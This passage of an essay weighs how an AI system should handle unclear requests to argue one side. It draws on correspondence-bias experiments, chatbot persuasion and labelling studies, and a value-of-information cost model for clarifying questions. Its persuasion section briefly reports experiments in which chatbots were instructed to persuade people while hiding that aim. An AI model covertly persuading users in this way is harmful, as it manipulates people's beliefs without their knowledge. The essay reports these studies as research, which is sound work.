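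Many users will object that they already see too many caveats. If every argument starts with a warning and ends with objections, the warnings slow people down and they learn to skip them. Hospitals have had this problem with prescribing software. Doctors who see an alert on nearly every prescription get used to clicking past alerts, including the ones that matter.

This objection applies to Anthropic's rule because the rule also covers people who plainly ask for persuasive writing. A student who asks for a debate speech gets the framing and the opposing views anyway, so she is already used to ignoring them when she later asks about something where the frame is unclear.

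An assistant can reduce the problem by using markers only where the frame is unclear or a mistake would be serious, and by making them specific. Readers soon stop noticing "This is a one-sided argument" because it could go on any brief. They are more likely to take in "Here's how someone who wanted you to leave would put it", which is specific to the conversation and leads into the argument. It takes perhaps two seconds to read and needs no answer.

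This reply is partly a guess. It holds only if readers notice markers that are rare and well worded and then discount the argument that follows, which they may not do.

### Drafts and copies

A marker can also spoil a text that someone means to use as written. The employee who wants to persuade his manager can't send a memo that begins "Supporters of a four-day week would say", because he is a supporter himself. If the assistant closes the memo with the opposing arguments, the employee has to remember to delete them, or his manager will receive those too.

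The assistant can put the marker and the objections in the chat and keep them out of the draft. Claude's apps can save a document as a separate file, and in the exchange on Language Log, Claude considered whether to present its essay in the chat or as a file. If the memo is in a file, the assistant can write in the chat, "This argues your side only. Your manager will probably ask who covers Fridays." This also fits Anthropic's rule that Claude should end its *response* with opposing perspectives, since the rule doesn't require them to be in the document. If a program will use the text, the assistant can put the marker in a separate field. Saparina and Lapata recommend their format for such uses partly because software can easily separate the interpretations from the answers.

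A note outside the draft saying which reading the assistant took is lost when someone copies only the draft. The more clearly the assistant separates the note from the draft, the more likely this is.

Sometimes the loss is harmless. The manager who gets the memo knows that an employee sent it and correctly takes it as that employee's case. By sending it, the employee adopts the argument, much as a minister adopts a speech somebody else wrote. The memo can still mislead the manager about the facts, but a marker about the assistant's views wouldn't prevent that.

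The loss matters more when people pass the text on as the assistant's own answer. If the employee pastes the argument into an email under the words "I asked Claude about a four-day week and this is what it said", his manager will naturally take it for a recommendation. The user who is unhappy at work could even mislead herself if she copies the three sentences for leaving into her notes, rereads them after a bad week, and remembers them as advice.

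No placement solves this completely. A neutral title inside the file, such as "Arguments for a four-day week", stays with the text when somebody forwards the whole document but is lost when he copies one paragraph. Attribution within the sentences ("supporters point out that tired staff make mistakes") stays with almost any copied passage, but it makes a speech dull, and the employee would have to take it out of his memo. An assistant can reasonably use attribution by default when it doesn't know what the text is for, and drop it when the user says she will be giving a speech or signing a letter.

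The correction about bed rest should go into the argument itself. "Doctors used to prescribe rest because movement hurt, until trials showed that people who stayed active did better" still gives the old reasoning, and anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the correction.

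## Whether readers mistake an argued position for the writer's own

An assistant can safely argue a position on request only if readers don't mistake the argument for the assistant's own opinion. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how well people make this distinction with human writers. More recently, political scientists have run large experiments on how much chatbots change people's minds.

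These two lines of research deal with different harms. The firm's owner who reads a brief for the four-day week may conclude that the assistant favours the idea, and she may also come to favour it herself, but either can happen without the other. A student who asked for a debate speech may know that the assistant would have argued the other side just as readily, and still be convinced by the speech. Someone with a bad back may take the case for bed rest as the assistant's advice and ignore it.

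### The Castro essays

The classic evidence on the first harm comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In its first experiment, 51 Duke University students each read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Some essays defended Castro and others criticised him, and all were deliberately mediocre. The exam question, printed above the essay, either let the writer pick a side or assigned him one.

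The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude by predicting how far he would agree or disagree with ten statements about Cuba, each on a seven-point scale. The total could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The readers' own attitudes averaged 32.

The second experiment presented the text as the opening speech in a college debate, because students know that debaters often defend positions they don't hold. Either the team's adviser had assigned the side or the debater had chosen it.

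| Average attitude that readers attributed to the writer | Chose to defend Castro | Chose to criticise him | Assigned to defend | Assigned to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (exam answer) | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Second experiment (debate speech) | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |

The last two columns differ by 21 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, so readers still gave the assigned essays some weight. Knowing about the assignment roughly halved the gap between the two sides.

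Readers of an assigned defence of Castro in the second experiment understood that the debater had little choice, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers had to write an assigned speech themselves first, which made no systematic difference. A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, and the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on. Listeners still inferred an attitude that matched the speech. The list made it less likely that they did so because they thought only a sympathiser could come up with good arguments, as readers of the Castro defence might have thought.

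Readers disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the first experiment, estimates of the writer's own view varied far more for the assigned defence of Castro than for any other essay. Some readers apparently took the essay as the writer's sincere opinion, while others discounted it almost entirely. An assistant that writes the same brief for two users should therefore expect them to read it differently, even if both know why it is one-sided.

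Later studies have found much the same. Nalipay (2017) repeated the first experiment in *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, with 145 college students in the Philippines and essays on a new reproductive health law. On the same scale, readers' estimates of the writer's view differed between the two sides by 20.7 points when the writer had chosen his position and 21.3 points when he had not. The readers understood the instruction, but it made no significant difference to their estimates.

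Warning readers that an essay may not reflect its writer doesn't help much either. Carleton College's *Miller, Jones, & Hinkle (1981)*, a teaching summary, describes a version in which 95 students wrote essays presenting themselves as extreme introverts or extreme extraverts, regardless of their actual personalities. They then swapped essays and guessed how the writers had originally rated themselves. The experimenters told half of them that the study was about how instructions make people hard to judge, and that the essays might not be accurate. This reduced the gap between guesses for the two kinds of essay only from 1.9 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, even though every reader had followed the same sort of instruction minutes earlier.

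Psychologists call this tendency *correspondence bias*, and it also occurs outside essays. *Confusing Context with Character* (2022) found it in games played for money. Players would pay to receive what a partner from a cooperative game chose to give away, even though the game they had played together was chosen at random.

### Is the inference a mistake?

Some psychologists think the readers were reasoning quite well. *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) argues that an assigned essay would reveal nothing about its writer only if everybody obeyed the assignment, and often they don't. In a 1980 study it cites, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If opponents refuse more often than supporters do, the people who comply include a larger share of supporters than the population at large.

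Suppose that 20% of students support Castro, and that all of the supporters and 70% of the others would write an essay defending him if told to. Of 100 students, 20 supporters and 56 others would write one. A reader who sees such an essay should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that its writer supports Castro from 20% to about 26% (20 in 76). If every student complied, the estimate should stay at 20%.

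Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, turns this into a model of the whole attitude scale. Let *a* be the writer's true attitude, *p* the position he has to argue, and *s* the strength of the instruction, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). On average, his essay expresses the position *a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*. If *s* is 0.5, a writer at −2 who is told to argue for +2 will on average write a neutral essay. If *s* is 1, he will argue for +2 whatever he thinks, so readers can't infer his attitude from the essay. Jennings could reproduce the averages in the first Castro experiment by working backwards from the essay to the attitude, with *s* set at 0.6 and the assumption that few students supported Castro.

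So the readers may have reasoned consistently from their assumptions. Jennings thinks their conclusions were probably still wrong, because they underrated the instruction's effect. When students judge essays that other participants actually wrote under instruction, their guesses are closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers report.

This defence of the readers is much weaker when the writer is an AI assistant. Pradhan and colleagues found that current models argue an assigned side at close to full strength. In Jennings's terms, *s* is very nearly 1, so anyone who knows the user asked for a case should learn almost nothing from it about the assistant's view. But users may not assume this. Many have seen a chatbot refuse a request, and someone who thinks assistants decline what they disapprove of could reasonably take compliance as a sign of approval.

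Another objection is that the experiments themselves lead readers to attribute a view to the writer. Kim and Park (2018), in *Methodological Errors in Attitude Attribution Paradigm*, a Korean paper on American students, point out that a scale from disagreement to agreement has no option for a reader who can't tell what the writer thinks. The midpoint means that the writer is neutral, not that the reader is unsure.

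In the first study, students read an essay on whether talking face to face is better than e-mail or the telephone. Before estimating the writer's attitude, they said whether they could judge it correctly. When the writer had chosen his side, 6% said they could not, compared with 44% when the side had been assigned. Among the students who said they could not judge, the essay's side had no detectable effect on the estimates, but there were only 25 of them, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The other 56% of students given an assigned essay thought they could judge, and in the results as a whole the essay's side still had its usual effect on the estimates.

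Kim and Park's second study used the same essays but didn't first ask students whether they could tell what the writer thought. The gap between the assigned essays was 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.9 in the first study. Asking that question may make people more careful about guessing, but the comparison is only suggestive because the students came from different universities and the instructions differed slightly. An assistant could try to encourage the same caution by adding words such as "this doesn't tell you what I'd recommend" to its frame marker.

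I think the method exaggerates the effect but doesn't create it. Across these studies, knowing about the assignment reduced the gap by between zero and about two thirds.

### Writers who think their meaning is obvious

The readers in these experiments at least knew what the writer had been asked to do. When a request is unclear, the assistant doesn't know what the user wants, and the user may not realise this.

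Kruger, Epley and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005). Students sent each other short statements, some serious and some sarcastic, either by e-mail or as voice recordings. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in either medium. Partners who heard the recordings were right 73% of the time, but those who read the e-mails were right only 56% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The recipients were also overconfident, believing they had got about 90% right. Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, meaning that a writer who "hears" the sarcasm as she types finds it hard to imagine the words without it.

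A user who types "make the case for a four-day working week" is in much the same position. If she has a debate tomorrow, the request seems complete to her because she is thinking about the debate. The same words seem complete to the firm's owner, who is thinking about her twelve employees. Each would probably be surprised if the assistant asked what she meant, but her surprise would show only that she had a purpose in mind, not that the request conveyed it.

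This also probably limits how much it helps to tell users to write clearer prompts. People add context when they notice that it's missing, and here they mostly don't notice. Likewise, the employee who forwards his memo remembers asking for one side and may forget that his manager doesn't know this.

The 56% figure is weak evidence of how often an assistant guesses the frame correctly, because sarcasm differs from an unclear frame and today's assistants may read tone far better than students did in 2005. The senders' overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the person writing the message.

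### When the writer is a chatbot

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people attribute an argued position to the chatbot that wrote it. Pradhan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as classifiers instead of human readers. The classifiers labelled nearly all the arguments a model had been assigned to make as that model's own view.

The nearest test with people, *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022), used a robot. In it, 231 American adults who supported legal medical marijuana watched a one-minute speech for or against it. The speaker was either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the researchers said the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Viewers rated what the speaker "truly believes" on a seven-point scale. The human's average rating was 5.5 after a speech in favour and 3.9 after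 a speech against. The robot's ratings were 5.8 and 2.6, about twice the gap. The gap did not differ significantly between chosen and assigned positions, and viewers were more confident about the robot's attitude than the human's.

The paper suggests that the common knowledge that people program robots may explain this result, though one might have expected it to produce the opposite. If viewers think that a robot has no inner life apart from its program, then what it says is its attitude, and it has no hidden opinion for an instruction to override. On that reading, people who say that the robot "believes" something may mean little by it, and might not rely on the belief as they would on a friend's.

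A chatbot also differs from Pepper in that it has no face or voice in an ordinary chat, and the person reading its argument is usually the one who asked for it. People who made the request themselves should find it hard to forget that the position was assigned, though the students who swapped personality essays also had good reason to remember their assignments.

An experiment that settled the matter for assistants would need to separate the user from later readers, and to measure reliance as well as belief. It could go as follows:

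1. Researchers give each participant a purpose, such as advising a small firm or preparing for a debate, and ask for a request in the participant's own words. A second group sees only the assistant's answer.
2. The answer argues for or against the four-day week, chosen at random. It comes unmarked, with a frame marker, with opposing points added, or with the assistant's own assessment.
3. Participants say what the assistant would recommend if somebody asked it directly, with "I can't tell" as an option. They also say what they would now do themselves.
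4. Researchers compare these guesses with what the assistant does recommend when they ask it repeatedly in neutral words.
5. Two weeks later, participants say what they remember the assistant advising.

The main result would be the gap between people who read the case for and those who read the case against. If the gap were close to zero among users who had typed the request, the first harm would mainly affect people like the employee's manager. Repeating the study with a case for bed rest would show whether people take more care when their health depends on it. Recent persuasion experiments have recruited well over a thousand people each, so a study of this size is feasible.

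### Whether the argument changes minds

The evidence is much stronger for the second harm, which doesn't depend on readers being mistaken about the assistant's opinion. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Short conversations shifted opinions. The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, and tailoring arguments to the individual helped far less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

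That finding raises a concern about the performance policy. A good brief for the four-day week is full of facts and evidence, so the better the assistant writes it, the more it is likely to persuade readers.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra, a current model, about one of 60 policies. The chatbot argued for the policy, using Hackenburg and colleagues' most effective instructions, which told it to hide its aim. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after two to six turns. This is closer to a high estimate than a typical one, because they had picked issues on which people had proved easy to persuade.

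These participants had not asked anyone to persuade them. A user who requests a case for X may be more open to it because she already leans that way, or more guarded because she knows she asked for only one side. The experiments also concern public policy, so they provide little evidence about whether an argument for resigning would lead anybody to resign.

### Labels and warnings

Governments have responded to AI persuasion mainly by requiring labels showing that a machine is involved, but such labels hardly affect persuasion. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot.

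In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about its author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone told that the author was an AI believed it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent AI label and a permanent banner likewise did not change the 13.1-point effect. Almost everyone in that study knew they were talking to a chatbot even without the label.

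A "one side only" label may be more informative than "Written by AI" to someone who has just typed a request into ChatGPT, because she already knows that an AI wrote the text but may not know that it argues only one side.

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which were closer to a frame marker. They included the position it would argue, the method it would use and an order to conceal its purpose. This group's support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

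The result is encouraging for markers, but a marker on a requested brief would probably do less. The disclosure revealed that a campaign was secretly trying to persuade people, which is more alarming than "here is the case supporters would make". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested naming the position and revealing the concealment together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed to the reduction. They also cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure does little when the persuasive purpose is already plain. A student who asked for a debate speech would learn nothing from a marker, but the firm's owner might learn a lot, which is another reason to use markers selectively.

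The wording of a warning also matters. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Such warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a vaguer notice that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct it. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have engaged with the arguments.

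In that study, though, ChatGPT was defending what most academic economists think, so the warning kept people from being corrected. A marker could have the same drawback: if the assistant introduces sound evidence for staying active as "the case doctors would make", a person with back pain may discount advice she ought to follow. It is better to use markers only for arguments the assistant isn't putting forward as its own, and to state facts it would stand behind without them.

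Even people who notice bias can be swayed by it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people talked with politically slanted models without being told of the slant, and those who recognised it moved towards the model's position as much as those who didn't. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. After participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved no differently from before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice may have affected the ratings.

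*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar split in an earlier study. People thought an adviser less competent when they learned that it was an AI, but were as willing as before to use its advice. A company testing a frame marker therefore has to measure what users believe before and after reading the argument, rather than rely on them saying that they discounted it.

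### What the evidence implies for each policy

Asking first ensures the user knows what kind of text is coming. The Castro experiments suggest that this knowledge helps but doesn't fully protect her, because the readers in them also knew. After choosing "the supporters' case", the owner may still feel that the assistant is on the supporters' side. She may also find the case convincing, which asking about the frame doesn't prevent.

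The performance policy carries the most risk if the assistant leaves the text unmarked. A user who knows what she asked for is like a reader who knows that an essay's position was assigned. Someone who sees only the answer is more like a reader who thinks the writer chose the position, and in most of these studies such readers inferred a much stronger attitude than those who knew it was assigned. People also tend to believe what they hear unless they suspect a reason to doubt it, which suggests the same risk.

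Adding opposing points may make readers think the writer disagrees with the position being argued. In the second Castro experiment, some debaters with an assigned side delivered a balanced speech. Readers put those assigned to criticise Castro at about 40 on the scale, and those assigned to defend him at 33. They apparently reasoned that a debater who wouldn't commit to his side must disagree with it. A user who asks for the case for a four-day week and gets an even-handed survey may likewise decide that the assistant opposes the idea. A full argument followed by two sentences of objections is less likely to give that impression, but nobody has tested this.

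If the assistant gives its own view, readers who attribute the position to it are correct, so the first harm largely disappears. The second harm remains and depends on whether the assistant is right. An assistant that sincerely argues for a mistaken view can persuade readers as much as one arguing for a view it doesn't hold, and it has no reason to warn them that the text covers only one side.

For an immediate answer, the remedy with the best direct support is a label at the start, though that support comes only from experiments on campaigns and party bias. The label should name the side being argued, and it should come before the argument, as the effective warnings did. Readers who know they are reading advocacy can still be persuaded by it, as those who saw the chatbot's full instructions were.

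An explicit assessment is probably more effective than a marker at preventing the first harm. Readers in the attribution experiments had to guess the writer's attitude because nobody told them. A sentence like "My own view is that you should find another job first" leaves much less to guess, even if the user has just read three good reasons for resigning.

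## When a question is worth its cost

When a request is unclear, an assistant can ask a question, answer and say which interpretation it assumed, or guess without saying so. A question takes some of the user's time, and stating the interpretation takes less. A wrong guess may do almost no harm or a great deal. Decision theorists weigh such options by calculating the *value of information*.

### What an answer is worth

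The value of information is how much better the assistant expects its next action to be once it has an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should ask questions, traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Howard considered perfect information, which settles the matter completely. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains that its value is the most a decision maker would pay to have it before acting. This value can't be negative, because she can ignore a useless fact. But finding out the fact usually costs something, which she has to subtract.

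An assistant doesn't know in advance what the user will reply. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), which used this idea to rank clarifying questions, therefore averages over the possible replies, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the average into a rule for AI agents:

- The value of a question is the result the assistant expects after hearing the reply, minus the result it expects from acting now.
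- The assistant should ask only if this value is greater than the cost of the question to the user.

A user's reply that wouldn't change what the assistant writes has no value under this rule, however much uncertainty it removes. If the assistant already knows that a student needs a debate speech, learning that the debate is on Thursday doesn't help it write one.

Whether to ask a question depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues tested their method on booking flights, shopping online, and two guessing games. Naming the right animal earned 1 point in one game, and diagnosing the right disease earned 10 in the other. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold, but researchers had to reset the threshold for each task because a model's confidence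 doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), released in September, presents REVOIR, the most detailed version of this rule for assistants. REVOIR needs no training and runs an existing language model through a series of steps before each reply. One question from the paper's tests is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.

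1. **Beliefs about intent.** The model lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the remake. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
2. **The value of asking.** The model proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, updates the weights, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores how well that answer would satisfy the user. REVOIR averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the messages. Messages cost nothing within a word limit, for example 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and a growing amount beyond it.
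3. **The value of acting.** The model drafts an answer to give immediately and scores it against the same five intents. If the user will be able to correct the answer, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt, multiplied by the chance that a correction comes.
4. **The comparison.** REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it answers. After each reply from the user, it starts again from the first step.

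REVOIR differs from earlier methods in its third step. Those methods mostly assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant answers, so a clarifying question was the only way to learn what the user meant.

### What the tests found

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tried REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions from a dataset of 2,000, with one language model simulating the user and another grading the final answer from 0 to 1. The grades fell in a narrow range. A small Llama model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and only 0.62 when it was given the right answer to reword.

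When the first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR asked about two questions per conversation and scored 0.54. When the user could correct the answer, it asked one question on average, received 1.25 corrections and scored 0.56. With looser word limits, allowing corrections cut the number of questions from 5.6 to 2.6. REVOIR often calculated that asking a question would gain nothing over answering and letting the user object.

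A variant that tried to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not this improved the answer, asked more questions than REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini, this variant and a similar method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR and got about the same grades.

Letting the model decide when to ask, through its own written reasoning, worked less well. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. The extra reasoning apparently went into refining an answer to the model's existing interpretation of the request. A user who turns on deep reasoning for a serious decision may therefore get a more polished answer that still misreads the request.

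The grading also favoured answers that covered every reading. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from two films and two television versions. Answers like this, given without a clarifying question, scored higher than every method that involved asking one, partly because the graders did not penalise length. This result gives some support to answering both readings at once when each answer is a single line, which is rarely the case when one of them is a debate speech.

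The second test was household planning. A simulated user asked for something like an omelette for breakfast and had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44% | 9.8 |
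| Always ask | 52% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Model told all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR thus did better than the fine-tuned policy with about a fifth as many questions. But the result depended on how it represented its beliefs. The best versions assessed each preference separately. Versions that assessed whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% without examples, about the same as ordinary prompting.

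### The correction that doesn't come

REVOIR asks fewer questions by relying on users to correct its misreadings. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent. If it gives a weight of 0.8 to "the user wants the supporters' case" and 0.2 to "the user wants my view", it puts the chance of a correction at 0.2. That is also its estimate of the chance that it guessed wrong, so in effect it assumes that users correct every misreading.

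Relying on the user to correct a wrong guess is reasonable for the question about Santa, because a user who had the 1994 film in mind will see the date 1947 and object. When the frame is unclear, it is reasonable only if the user would notice the mistake. A student who wanted a brief will object to getting an opinion, but the firm's owner who mistakes a brief for advice will see nothing to correct. An assistant that relied on her to object would skip a question it needed to ask.

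Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with "inattentive" users, who answered some clarifying questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." In the main version they did so a fifth of the time, and REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the first answer was final. It also held up in further tests with a small model where users were dismissive up to 90% of the time. But under the simulator's instructions, these users knew exactly what they had meant, and when they could correct an answer, they still compared it with that. The tests therefore don't cover someone like the firm's owner, who would gladly have answered a question but doesn't know that she has misread the reply.

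A check with real people suggests that people miss errors even with plain facts. Nine people read conversations from the tests, along with the user's intended meaning, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They accepted ten answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. One family of its simulated users never lies or changes the goal but doesn't volunteer corrections. With these users, agents made mistakes such as committing to the first workable option without checking for others. But the agents were handling orders and faulty devices, so the test doesn't cover unclear frames.

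In real chats, users usually don't say when something has gone wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% as involving some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Among conversations with more than one user turn, that share was 50%. In one common type of failure, which they call the *silent mismatch*, the AI's answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither side notices. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, where, as in advocacy, there is no fact to check the text against.

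They also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. Failures fell from 42% to under 10%, but most of those that remained were still invisible. The figures overstate how often users fail to notice, because some users surely saw the problem and left without saying so. But whether users leave or don't notice, an assistant waiting for a correction doesn't get one.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much unnoticed errors matter. Only the way the numbers combine is meant to be taken seriously.

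A user types "make the case for X". There is a 0.2 chance that she wants the assistant's own view, and otherwise she wants a performance. A misreading she notices carries a penalty of 1, roughly the annoyance of asking again. One she doesn't notice carries a penalty of *M*, which depends on what she does with the answer. A clarifying question carries a penalty of 0.5 and always gets a correct reply.

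If a user wanted an opinion and gets a performance that isn't labeled as one, she notices 30% of the time. Adding a label raises this to 90% but adds 0.1 in reading time for every user. A user who wanted a performance and gets an opinion always notices.

The expected costs are:

- **Unmarked performance:** 0.2 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × *M*) = 0.06 + 0.14*M*
- **Marked performance:** 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *M*) = 0.28 + 0.02*M*
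- **Asking:** 0.5
- **Own view:** 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

| Policy | *M* = 1 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked performance | **0.20** | 1.46 | 14.06 |
| Marked performance | 0.30 | **0.48** | 2.28 |
| Asking | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| Own view | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At *M* = 1, an unnoticed mistake is no worse than a noticed one, and the assistant should write the performance without comment. At *M* = 10, the marked performance is slightly better than asking, and at *M* = 100, asking is much better.

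The unmarked and marked performances have equal totals when 0.06 + 0.14*M* = 0.28 + 0.02*M*, so *M* = 0.22/0.12, or about 1.8. The marked performance and the question have equal totals when 0.28 + 0.02*M* = 0.5, so *M* = 11. Between these two values of *M*, the marked performance has the lowest total.

This is the value-of-information rule in another form. A correct reply keeps the assistant from making a mistake, so its value equals the cost of the best alternative to asking. At *M* = 10 that value is 0.48, slightly less than the cost of the question.

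An assistant that assumed every error gets noticed would treat *M* as 1 in every case. It would estimate the cost of the unmarked performance at 0.20 and never ask, even when the true cost was 14.

### Changing the numbers

The switch points depend heavily on *p*, the chance that the user wants the assistant's view. The switch from unmarked to marked comes at *M* = 1 + 1/(6*p*), and the switch from marked to asking comes at *M* = 4/*p* − 9.

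| Chance that the user wants the assistant's view | Unmarked performance is cheapest up to | Marked performance is cheapest up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *M* = 4.3 | *M* = 71 |
| 0.1 | *M* = 2.7 | *M* = 31 |
| 0.2 | *M* = 1.8 | *M* = 11 |
| 0.3 | *M* = 1.6 | *M* = 4.3 |
| 0.4 | *M* = 1.4 | never |

Above these points the assistant should ask. Once *p* passes about 0.38, so many users need protecting that a marker is never the most efficient way to protect them. Above 0.5 the assistant should give its view, whatever the stakes, because most users want it and the others will notice and say so.

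The marker also has to raise noticing to at least 53% or so to ever be the best choice. If it raised noticing only to 50%, the assistant would go straight from an unmarked performance to a question at about *M* = 3. Nobody has measured how often users notice a frame marker, so the wide range in which the marker is the best choice is the least certain part of the example.

It is also optimistic to assume that users always answer the question correctly, since people in the product-search study sometimes contradicted plain facts in front of them. If 15% of users pick the wrong option and the assistant writes what they picked without a marker, the cost of asking is 0.63 + 0.021*M*, which is higher than the cost of the marked performance at every value of *M*. If the assistant asks and also marks any performance it writes, the cost at *M* = 100 is about 1.02, which is much better than 2.28 but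 worse than the 0.8 for giving its own view. A confusing question can therefore lose most of its value, and the marker is still useful even when the question is good.

The own-view policy looks safe here only because the calculation assumes that users always notice an opinion they didn't want. The sceptic who mistakes a half-hearted case for the best one available doesn't notice. If one user in ten made this mistake, and it did as much harm as the owner's, the policy's cost would be 1.52 at *M* = 10, though the mistake will usually do less harm than that.

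### The three requests

An unnoticed misreading of "make the case for a four-day working week" mostly leaves somebody with a lopsided opinion, so *M* might be between 1 and 5. The assistant should write the supporters' case, and one short marker is probably worth including. If the student has mentioned her debate, *p* falls to perhaps 0.01, and the marker isn't worth including until *M* reaches about 18. If the owner has said she has twelve employees and must decide by Friday, *p* may be well above 0.5, and the assistant should say what it thinks.

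"Make the case for me quitting my job" has a much higher *M*, and a higher *p* because the user is talking about her own life. At *p* = 0.4 and *M* = 20, the cost is 5.7 for an unmarked performance, 1.3 for a marked one and 0.5 for a question. Asking is also more useful than these figures show, because the reply will probably include facts about savings or a new job that the assistant needs in either frame.

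With bed rest, *M* might be 100 for a person in pain. Asking then has the lowest total cost of the four policies, even if only one user in twenty wants advice. But the assistant can also reduce *M* by first saying that staying active usually works better, then giving the old case for rest with a marker. Someone who misses the marker has still read the correction. If this lowers *M* from 100 to 2 and the extra sentence adds another 0.1, the total at *p* = 0.2 is 0.42, which is less than the cost of a question. For settled facts, then, the assistant can put the correction first and answer without asking.

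### When the user is away

The example assumes that the user is at her keyboard. If she is asleep, the price of a question includes the wait until morning.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. It assigns separate costs to interrupting her, to the time she spends answering, and to each period in which a task stays unfinished. While waiting for a reply, an agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it, so an agent with a lot of such work may do better to ask sooner. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer in its records. The paper's policy for coordinating questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

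Their search option is less useful for frames, since records of past orders may contain a delivery deadline but seldom show how someone wants an argument to be taken. Working while waiting for an answer is more useful. If a user asks for the case for a proposal, the assistant can collect evidence on both sides before it knows whether to write a one-sided brief or a judgement.

A large job also spreads the cost of a question over many answers. Suppose a company wants the case for each of five hundred proposals by morning, and the same frame applies to them all. Even at *M* = 1, unmarked performances have an expected cost of 0.20 each, or 100 in total, while asking the manager one question before she goes home costs 0.5. If the assistant recognises the problem only after she has left, it can't ask. With the invented numbers, the marked performance then has the lowest expected cost up to *M*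 = 26, and the assistant's own view has the lowest beyond that.

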